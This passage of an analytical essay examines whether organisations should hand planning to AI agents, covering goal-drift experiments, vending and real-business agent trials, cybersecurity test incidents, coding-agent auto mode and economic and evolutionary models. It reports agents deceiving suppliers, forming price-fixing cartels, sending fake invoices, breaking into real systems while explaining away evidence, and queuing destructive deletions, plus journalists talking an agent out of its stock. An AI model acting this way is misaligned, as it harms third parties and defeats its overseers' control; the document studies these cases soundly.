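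| What the newer model had to do | Models that consistently stayed at zero drift or got back to it |
|---|---|
| Withstand 30 quarters of pressure from the start | All seven |
| Take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Take over after a 16-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Take over after a 32-quarter temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |

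In the hardest case, most models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited, the same pattern Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown.

This matters because companies increasingly split long jobs between agents. The delivery company might use a cheap model to adjust routes overnight and a stronger one to review the week. If the cheap model has slowly started to put saving diesel ahead of punctuality, the stronger one reads a long log in which that priority looks like company policy. It could then continue the mistake, even though the owners may see it as a safeguard. The owners also can't count on catching the problem by asking the agent what its goal is. That would have worked fairly well with the 2024 models, whose stated goals largely matched their behaviour, but several of the newer ones recognised the right goal and still didn't follow it.

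Passing on a summary instead of the full log is also risky. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes "governance decay", in which compressing an agent's record to save space can silently erase the agent's constraints. If the summary omits "every address stays", the next agent can't know that the rule existed. The safest handover probably repeats the owners' original wording in full, even if it leaves out other things.

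A supervising agent might also help. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so a check at the end may find it only after a lot of wasted work. It proposes training a separate steering agent to detect and correct drift during the work.

In one test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt so that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning mostly did too. The test was somewhat unfair, because the edited prompt was the only sign of the change. A manager who sent a message saying "the goal has changed" would presumably do better. Still, the weak form of the thesis depends on people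 being able to revise an agent's goals, and editing the prompt was sometimes not enough to do that.

Inherited drift also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. All of these experiments give the agent a choice between two clear goals, which is rare in real work. The models are at least a year old, and GPT-5.1's results suggest that training can largely remove the problem.

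### Agents that run a business

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on a job closer to the delivery agent's, managing a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures in carrying out the steps had no clear connection with when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to be the cause.

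The best models have since become much steadier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The leading models keep working at the same rate all year without getting worse. GPT-6 Astra, which led in September 2026, finished with $15,515 on average. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much. Strategy probably explains much of the gap, since the leading models stand out by negotiating well and finding cheaper suppliers.

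In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model was told in its prompt that it would be "judged solely on" its bank account balance, and the models behaved accordingly. All three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

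These three did not collude with competitors, but some earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations at the company, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals.

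None of this is goal drift, because the models were trying to increase their bank balance, as they had been told to. The problem was partly the goal, which left out honesty and the law, and partly the strategy, since most human managers would know without being told that they shouldn't fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less than earlier models and showed no sign of their deceptive negotiating, but it also earned less. Results from one model aren't enough to tell whether honesty reduced its earnings.

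Models may also behave differently because they can tell that the shop isn't real. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested, and even recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. A model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may be more willing to cheat them, or it may be more careful because it thinks somebody is watching, so the simulation could overstate or understate how badly models would behave in a real shop.

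Trials with real money avoid some of this problem. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit by selling popular products. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude came close to success but failed in some curious ways. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it. Of the business trials, the reporters' vending machine trial looks most like the trading experiments, because people with other aims talked the agent out of pursuing its goal.

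*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs, which worked on both machines, went on to open AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Results so far are mixed. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports favourably on a Stockholm café where an agent called Mona had the lease, a budget and full authority over operations. But a visitor to Andon Labs' San Francisco shop in September found no customers, nothing useful for sale and mounting losses.

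The worst behaviour came from agents with the vaguest instructions. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible" (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours the agents had earned no revenue and had cost almost $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent invoices instead, billing strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the experiment, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

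Qwen's agent carried out its steps competently enough, but its strategy was flawed. Anyone who had seen the plan to invoice strangers could have stopped it immediately.

Clearer rules may prevent the abuses, but an agent still needs a good business idea. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a trial in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. That is very little time for a new business to turn a profit, so the losses alone are weak evidence of how well the agents planned.

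In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each, Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each, and GPT-6.2 Astra's made no sales and lost an average of $89 each. Astra therefore ranked first on profit mainly by spending very little, much as the delivery company improves its late rate by no longer delivering to the villages.

As agents have got better at individual steps, more of the remaining failures in these trials have come from strategy and from omissions in the goals. That makes human planning look more useful, but the trials don't test it directly, because none reran the same business with a person choosing the strategy. People might have picked better products, or might have slowed the agents down and lost just as much.

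### Keeping to the task and doing harm

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

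Anthropic found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". It did find recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

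It reached this view partly by rerunning the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The model went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

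People had set the goal in all four cases, so human goal-setting alone did not prevent the harm. A supporter of human planning can reply that high-level planning also includes deciding which systems are off limits, and none of the prompts specified that. Opus 4.7's response to the extra clues supports this reply.

Stating limits helps only if the agent respects them, which makes Mythos 5 a harder case. Anthropic built simulated replications of these and similar incidents, including one in which the only solution lay outside the stated limits. In one replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The configuration mistake was not essential either, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute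 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Such incidents seem very rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The models were also running without their usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something, and Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is judging its own products, though, and has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. A delivery agent is unlikely to break into anyone's computers, but it could still do harm by pursuing a legitimate target too hard, for instance by planning routes that drivers can only finish on time by speeding.

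### Departing from an instruction and departing from values

The trading experiments compare an agent's actions with its instructions. The argument for human planning, however, is about drift in the values of whole organisations, and an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still add to that. Sometimes an agent's drift from its goals would even be an improvement.

A low drift score is good only if the goal is good, as Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario shows. They instructed the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and pressured it with messages about the severity of patients' conditions and with deaths in the queue. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that gave in and put the sickest patients first would score badly for drift, while one that kept sorting by insurance as people died would score zero, the best possible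 score. The researchers chose this goal to create a conflict, not to recommend it to hospitals.

The delivery agent that drops the villages would also score zero for drift, and it would have scored worse if letters from villagers had persuaded it to keep a few addresses. Human staff often soften bad instructions like this. A depot clerk might keep sending a van to an elderly customer despite the new policy. Replacing the clerk with an agent that never drifts would remove that protection.

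An organisation's aims also depend on more than whether an agent follows instructions. Park found that a vendor's training can reverse the order in which a model ranks a company's stakeholders. A company that adopts such a model could start to favour investors over customers, or the other way round, without anyone giving or breaking an instruction. Competition could have a similar effect if it rewards the companies whose agents leave the most out. Tests of single agents would not detect either change.

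To measure value drift, researchers would have to follow real organisations for years. They would need to ask owners, staff and customers what they want, compare the answers with what each organisation does, and include some organisations where people still do the planning. They would also need to separate value drift from cases where people had changed their minds. Studies of agents so far are much shorter and narrower. The longest business simulation covers one year, the office shop ran for about a month, and the two contests between real businesses lasted about three days each.

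The experiments suggest that agents forgetting what they are told is a weaker reason for people to keep the planning with each generation of models. But the agents also have trouble undoing earlier decisions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on being able to change course later. For example, the owners might put the villages back into the company's goals and find six months later that the agent had included them in every new plan but had never reopened the depot.

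## Why does an organisation gain by handing over its planning?

A company hands over its planning when it expects to save more than it loses. A manager who plans costs money and takes longer than an agent, but an agent can lose the company money by picking a poor strategy or failing to reopen a depot. Companies tend not to count the losses that fall on other people.

### What one company saves

If the delivery agent plans the routes, the company pays for fewer hours of managers' work. It also avoids delays while the agent waits for an answer, which could last a whole weekend if a question comes up on Friday evening. When agents ask fewer questions, one manager can run several of them at once, perhaps one for each depot.

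The best figures on the gain from handing over planning come from software. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on most individual and team plans. Users previously had to approve many of the agent's actions one by one. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

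A ninefold increase in the time an agent works between questions matters most to someone who runs many agents. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then asks a question that takes the manager 5 minutes to answer. The agent is busy two thirds of the time, and the manager can keep three such agents going. A fourth would add nothing, because the manager would have no time to answer its questions. If each agent instead works for 90 minutes between questions, it is busy 95% of the time, which is only a modest improvement. But the manager can now keep 19 agents going and gets nine times as much work from them for each hour of attention.

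Actual output rose much less. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that auto mode users among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed changes to a codebase). The two figures cover different groups of users, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, if approvals had been the main constraint, output should have risen by more than a quarter. Many users probably run only one or two agents, and people still have to decide what to build and review the finished changes.

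Even the 25% may be too high. Anthropic sells the product, and its post doesn't explain how it made the comparison. People who adopted auto mode may have been keener users who would have shipped more anyway, or their work may have suited long runs. An agent can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

These figures show what companies gain by handing over the supervision of execution, not high-level planning. In some of Vorwerck's examples, companies hand over more. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight to improve the driving software's scores. They study the software's mistakes, propose a change, run experiments and continue from the results. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. People chose the score and let the agent choose the strategy for raising it. This works because the agent can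 use the score to check whether it is making progress. The delivery company's agent could use the late rate in the same way. That makes it tempting to hand over the strategy, but the company could then easily end up dropping the villages.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed also kept some decisions for themselves. Kai Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to checking by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send messages to people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action himself when the agent works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". These engineers seem to keep control where they would be held responsible for a mistake, but the seller chose these customers, so they may not be typical.

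### Cheap to do, expensive to check

An organisation saves less by handing work over if somebody still has to check it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which doing work becomes cheap but checking it doesn't. They conclude that companies will leave a growing share of the work unchecked.

The model ranks tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. For task *i*,

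cost of automating = *i* / *K*,

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. A company automates a task when this cost is below the human wage, *w*. For the same task,

cost of verifying = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *t* is the feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, and *S* is the stock of human experience. A company checks the work when this cost is below *B*, the most it would pay for checking.

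Companies can keep buying chips and collecting data for AI agents, but people's skill at checking the agents' work grows slowly, through practice, and can shrink. So the range of tasks that agents do expands faster than the range that people can practically check.

Suppose *w*, *B* and *S* are all 1, and *t* is 2*i*, so that harder tasks also take longer to show results. The company can then afford to check tasks up to 0.5. If *K* is 0.4, it automates tasks up to 0.4 and can check them all. If *K* doubles, it automates tasks up to 0.8 but can't afford to check those between 0.5 and 0.8, which are nearly 40% of what it has automated. If experience then falls by a fifth, because junior staff no longer do the routine work they used to learn from, the company can check only tasks up to 0.4, and half of the automated work goes unchecked.

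Companies use agents for this work anyway, because they keep the savings and other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of agent work, *s* is the share that people verify, and *τ* is how well the agents are aligned with what people intend, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 tasks, people check half, and *τ* is 0.9, then *X* is 5. The equivalent of five tasks looks finished but isn't what anyone wanted.

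Alignment also needs upkeep. It improves with the share of human time spent on steering and checking, *T*, and worsens with *G*, the gap between the share of tasks that agents can do and the share that people can check. It eventually settles at

*τ* = *T* / (*T* + *ηG*),

where *η* is how strongly the gap causes drift. In the example, the gap has reached 0.4. If *η* is 1, alignment settles at 0.2 when people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, and at 0.56 when they spend half. These values of *η* and *T* are only illustrative, so the equation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

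For the delivery company, the most useful variable is probably feedback latency, because it makes high-level planning the hardest work to check. A clerk can tell within a minute whether the agent removed the right postcode, but the owners may need years to find out whether leaving the villages damaged the company's reputation. Catalini and colleagues list corporate strategy among the areas that are too expensive to audit, and warn that an agent can do well there on short-term measures while the real failure takes years to appear. A human manager's strategy takes just as long to evaluate, and companies have always acted on plans they couldn't verify, but a person can't produce as many of them as an agent can.

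The prediction depends heavily on checking remaining expensive. Companies could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues assume that this makes drift much worse, because the checker and the agent share blind spots. How often they do is an empirical question, and in Anthropic's own tests auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Catalini and colleagues also point out that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is much easier to check than to do. Neither objection applies much to strategy, because a second AI system would also have to wait for the results. The model is therefore more convincing about planning than about most execution.

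### Why a company might keep a person in charge

A company can also lose money by handing over decisions, because people stop finding things out. The delivery manager could learn that the ferry to one village doesn't run in winter, or that a local shop would take in parcels for its neighbours, but that takes effort, and the manager has little reason to bother if the agent will decide anyway.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem. The owners put either the manager or the AI in charge. With probability *E*, the AI learns what each plan would yield and picks the one that is best for the owners, worth 1 to them. With probability *e*, the manager learns the same and picks a personal favourite, worth *α* to the owners. If whoever is in charge has learned nothing, they adopt the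 other's recommendation. The owners' expected payoff is

*eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* with the manager in charge,

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* with the AI in charge.

The manager chooses *e* by deciding how much effort to put in. When the AI is in charge, what the manager learns is useful only if the AI has found no plan. It is always useful when the manager is in charge, because the manager can replace the AI's plan with a preferred one. If effort lowers the manager's payoff by *e*²/2, the best choice is *e* = 1 − *E* with the AI in charge and *e* = 1 − *βE* with the manager in charge, where *β* measures how well the AI's plan suits the manager. The table uses invented values, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.5.

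| How often the AI knows the options | Manager's *e*, manager in charge | Manager's *e*, AI in charge | Owners' payoff, manager in charge | Owners' payoff, AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With these values, the owners do better with the manager in charge until the AI knows the options 87.5% of the time. In the second row, the AI is informed more often than the manager and makes better choices, but the manager should still decide. Athey told Miller (2020), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that being in charge "motivates them to pay attention".

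A company may even prefer a less reliable AI. Without AI, the manager in this example would find out everything and the owners would get 0.90, more than they get with an AI that knows the options half the time. This result is extreme because the invented effort cost lets a diligent manager become certain. But Athey and colleagues find more generally that a better AI can reduce a company's profit if people respond by making much less effort.

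This gives companies a selfish reason to keep people in charge, though that reason weakens as AI improves. The model also leaves out the manager's salary, which could matter more than the difference between 0.86 and 0.84. But it assumes that a well-informed AI picks exactly what the owners want. If the AI leaves out something they care about, such as the villages, the case for the manager gets stronger.

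### Two companies

Even if a company works all this out correctly, its choice can leave everyone worse off, because it has no reason to count harm to others. Suppose your delivery company and a rival each earn 10 with human planning. If either company delegates its planning to an agent, it gains 4 and the other loses 3. Delegating also causes 6 of harm through value drift, perhaps because customers come to distrust delivery companies in general, and each company bears half of that harm. Each cell of the table shows your company's earnings first, then the rival's.

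| | Rival keeps human planning | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| You keep human planning | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| You delegate | 11, 4 | 5, 5 |

If only you delegate, you gain 4 and bear 3 of the harm, so you earn 11. Your rival loses 3 in business and 3 in harm, and earns 4. If you both delegate, each of you gains 4, loses 3 in business to the other, and bears 3 in harm from each company's drift, so each earns 5.

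A company earns 1 more by delegating, whatever its rival does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its human planners, and 5 instead of 4 if the rival delegates. So both companies delegate, and each earns half of what it would have earned if neither had. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because even a manager who understands the whole table and is sure that the rival will keep its human planners still earns more by delegating.

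The result changes if each company that delegates has to bear all 6 of the harm it causes. If its rival keeps human planning, a company now gets 8 by delegating and 10 by keeping human planning. If its rival delegates, it gets 5 by delegating and 7 by keeping human planning. Human planning is better by 2 in both cases, although the agents have not changed. In general, a company gains by delegating as long as it bears less than two thirds of the harm, which is why liability rules matter.

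*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds the same structure in layoffs. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, *s*. The worker then spends less, which costs the industry *ℓ* in sales, but with *N* equal companies each one loses only *ℓ*/*N*. Each company therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. Their joint profit would be highest if each automated (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. If the wage is 1, *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.35, so companies in a very competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. With only two companies, they automate one and a half times as much. A monopolist automates the profit-maximising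 share because it bears the whole loss in sales.

More competition makes the problem in the delivery example worse in the same way. If four companies shared the harm equally, each would bear only 1.5 of the 6 it caused. But value drift differs from layoffs because lost sales show up in some company's accounts, while much of the harm from dropping the villages falls on villagers, who are no longer anybody's customers. The companies may therefore bear much less than half of the harm between them, and even a monopolist would delegate too much.

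### What the simple game leaves out

The owners of a real company don't know that the harm is 6. They see the gain in the first month and the harm perhaps years later, if they can trace it to the agent at all. They could also hand over only part of the planning, letting the agent plan routes while they decide which places to serve. And the game counts only the companies' earnings. If a company takes business from its rival by cutting prices, its customers gain, and they may gain more than the companies lose.

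The 4 is an assumption too. If the manager stops paying attention, as in Athey and colleagues' model, the gain from delegating could easily fall below 3, and then neither company would delegate. The companies also play the game only once, whereas real rivals compete repeatedly and the successful ones grow.

Prices might also restrain the agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agents' objective combines profit with a score from the unauthorised task. When agents everywhere divert more capacity to that task, companies have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents shift capacity back to it.

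This restraint weakens if diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely. A disaster reduces companies' profits but not the agents' scores, so agents gain less from useful work as the risk of disaster rises. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Extra checking may not help much, because when all companies check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Pinter finds that people can gain if companies together move some spending from AI capacity to checking. He asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates imply that diversion is low for now. This is weak evidence, because the models were estimating how often systems like themselves misbehave.

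Pinter's price mechanism works against agents that waste their company's resources, but not against a plan that makes money at somebody else's expense, as dropping the villages probably does. An agent that cared only about profit would have no reason to bring them back.

Competition can also change the goals that people choose. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a person who sends an agent to bargain often does better if the agent is less eager for a deal than they are. Human agents with exactly the right attitude are hard to find, but an owner could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If both delivery companies send very stubborn agents to negotiate a shared depot in the villages, they may end up with no depot, which neither company wanted, even though people set the agents' goals. Hadfield and Koh warn of a possible "race to the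 bottom" but don't show that it happens.

### Military tempo

In war, the side that decides faster can act before the other responds, so waiting for a person to decide may lead to deaths or a lost battle. The US Department of War (2026) built its AI strategy on this idea. In a January memorandum, it told senior leaders and commanders that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its seven leading projects develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and has set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy systems and how fast those systems operate.

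Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by speed of adoption instead of reliability. This is a little unfair, because the memorandum also calls for measuring how much the systems help missions. But the memorandum sets no limit on acceptable misalignment, so project leaders have a much clearer reason to hurry than to slow down.

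A state at war cares about being ahead of its enemy as well as about its own results, which makes the two-company problem harder to fix. Suppose each side bears all 6 units of harm from its own delegation, which was enough to make companies keep human planning. If only one side delegates, it gets 8 and its rival gets 7. A side that cares only about its lead will therefore delegate whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 10. Catalini and colleagues describe the same trap, using a coefficient *ψ* for how much a state minds its rival's strength. In this example, a state that subtracts *ψ* times its rival's result from its own will delegate once *ψ* is above two thirds.

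This reasoning doesn't hold for some of the largest military harms, because a nuclear war would ruin both sides. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that rivals can gain by limiting such weapons together, as they did in the Cold War, but that arms control isn't ready for AI. The paper describes an American command system that uses AI to sort and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster. One priority for the system is integration with nuclear command. The paper also cites simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated conflicts, in rare cases as far as nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a simulated crisis may not resemble a real one.

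Speed is a better reason to delegate execution than planning. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but military staff usually have days or weeks to plan a campaign, and governments take even longer to decide what a war is for. Fast execution can leave less time for these slower decisions. If an agent revises the campaign plan every hour, a commander who needs a day to think about it can approve the plan but has little chance to change it.

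### Laboratories that automate their own research

AI laboratories have an additional incentive, because their research can speed up their later research. Suppose that letting agents choose and run experiments makes a laboratory 10% faster each quarter, and that these gains compound. After two years, it would work more than twice as fast as a rival whose speed had not changed. A laboratory that waits for people to approve each experiment therefore risks losing much more than the first 10%.

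Catalini and colleagues predict that competing laboratories will give up some alignment to gain capability, leaving less alignment than would be best for everyone. They assume that laboratories care more about their relative position than about safety, and that work on alignment slows down capability. The second assumption doesn't always hold. At Nuro, engineers disliked approving every action, but the company's security and legal concerns ruled out skipping the checks entirely. Auto mode's automated check made the overnight runs acceptable. This safety measure made the product more useful, which gave its maker a commercial reason to build it, and it also led people to delegate more.

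Anthropic runs auto mode by default for all its own work in Claude Code. It reports that in one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic itself would have borne the loss of those training jobs, so it had a strong reason to build a check that could stop the deletions. It would have less reason to look for a research decision that made its next model slightly less trustworthy, because users and the public would bear much of that harm. The effects of such a decision would also take much longer to appear than those of a deleted training job, and agents might have based months of further research on it before anyone noticed.

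## Does competition favour those who drop human control?

Competition can spread delegation even if no owner changes their mind. Suppose companies whose agents do the planning carry 5% of all parcels and grow 10% faster each year than companies with human planners. After about 31 years they carry half of all parcels, although every company still plans as it did at the start. The shift is faster if other companies imitate the successful ones.

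So competition probably favours handing planning to AI agents wherever they plan more profitably than people. The case that it also favours AI systems that work against people is much weaker. But people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system stayed obedient.

### From drafting emails to setting strategy

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that evolution will shape AI systems and that the most successful ones will be selfish. He begins with an invented story in which AI systems first help with tasks like writing emails. People check the results carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save money. A company whose AI has made good adverts from detailed descriptions finds that it can just ask for a new campaign. To carry out open-ended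 requests like this, the AI needs access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. In the end, AI systems make the strategic decisions now reserved for chief executives and politicians, and companies and countries that hold back lose to their competitors.

The delivery agent could be promoted in the same way, from apologising to customers to planning routes to deciding which places to serve. Each promotion would reward a good record in the previous job, which may be a poor guide to how the agent would do the next one. For example, a record of good apologies wouldn't show how it would treat the villages when deciding where to deliver.

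Hendrycks then applies three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out.

| Condition | What it requires | Why Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ | Companies, armies and private users want different systems |
| Retention | Later versions resemble earlier ones | Developers modify old systems, imitate successful ones and reuse their data and training methods |
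| Differential fitness | Some variants spread more than others | People adopt and copy some systems more than others |

Evolution does not require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread, rivals copied it, and Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on Chrome's underlying technology. The speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and AI generations can be far shorter than biological ones.

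Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers can then mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. An AI system might similarly spread by appearing useful when it isn't, being hard to switch off, or gathering resources. Weak rules could also help a system spread, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". He therefore expects that even if some developers build considerate systems, less considerate ones will outcompete them.

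### Breeding or blind evolution

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, the minimum for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations by how closely they resemble the standard biological case. In that case, variation arises blindly and in small steps, offspring inherit from a few parents, and no one chooses who reproduces. AI development is closer to animal breeding, because developers redesign whole systems on purpose, borrow freely from competitors, and decide which systems to release.

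Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made most of them friendly. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication, and by that test AI systems are still domesticated. He adds that fierce competition between producers needn't make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Similarly, even hostile states want weapons they can control.

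The airline example works partly because everyone hears about a crash and the victims are the airline's customers. Neither is true of the villages. Boudry also points out that people breed some dogs to be aggressive to other animals but not to their owners. Domestication produces animals that suit whoever selects them, and an agent that reduces late deliveries by abandoning villagers suits the manager. The critique is therefore a good reply to the fear that market competition will breed rebellious agents, but it doesn't show that obedient agents are good for everybody.

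Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, but they are more worried that AI will cross it. Their main objection to the comparison with animals, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), is that farmers select for milk or fur, which leaves the animals as easy to control as before, while developers select for intelligence, which is what gives people control over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak comparison, because they can only choose moves, while an agent can send messages and run code.

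Boudry answers a second objection better. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that their differences may make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction.

In July 2026, in *Reply to Boudry*, the three researchers answered that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour and tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. For copying to become blind evolution, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete for many generations without people choosing among them. All sides agree that such evolution would be dangerous. Boudry thinks some systems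 will probably escape human control eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a final defeat.

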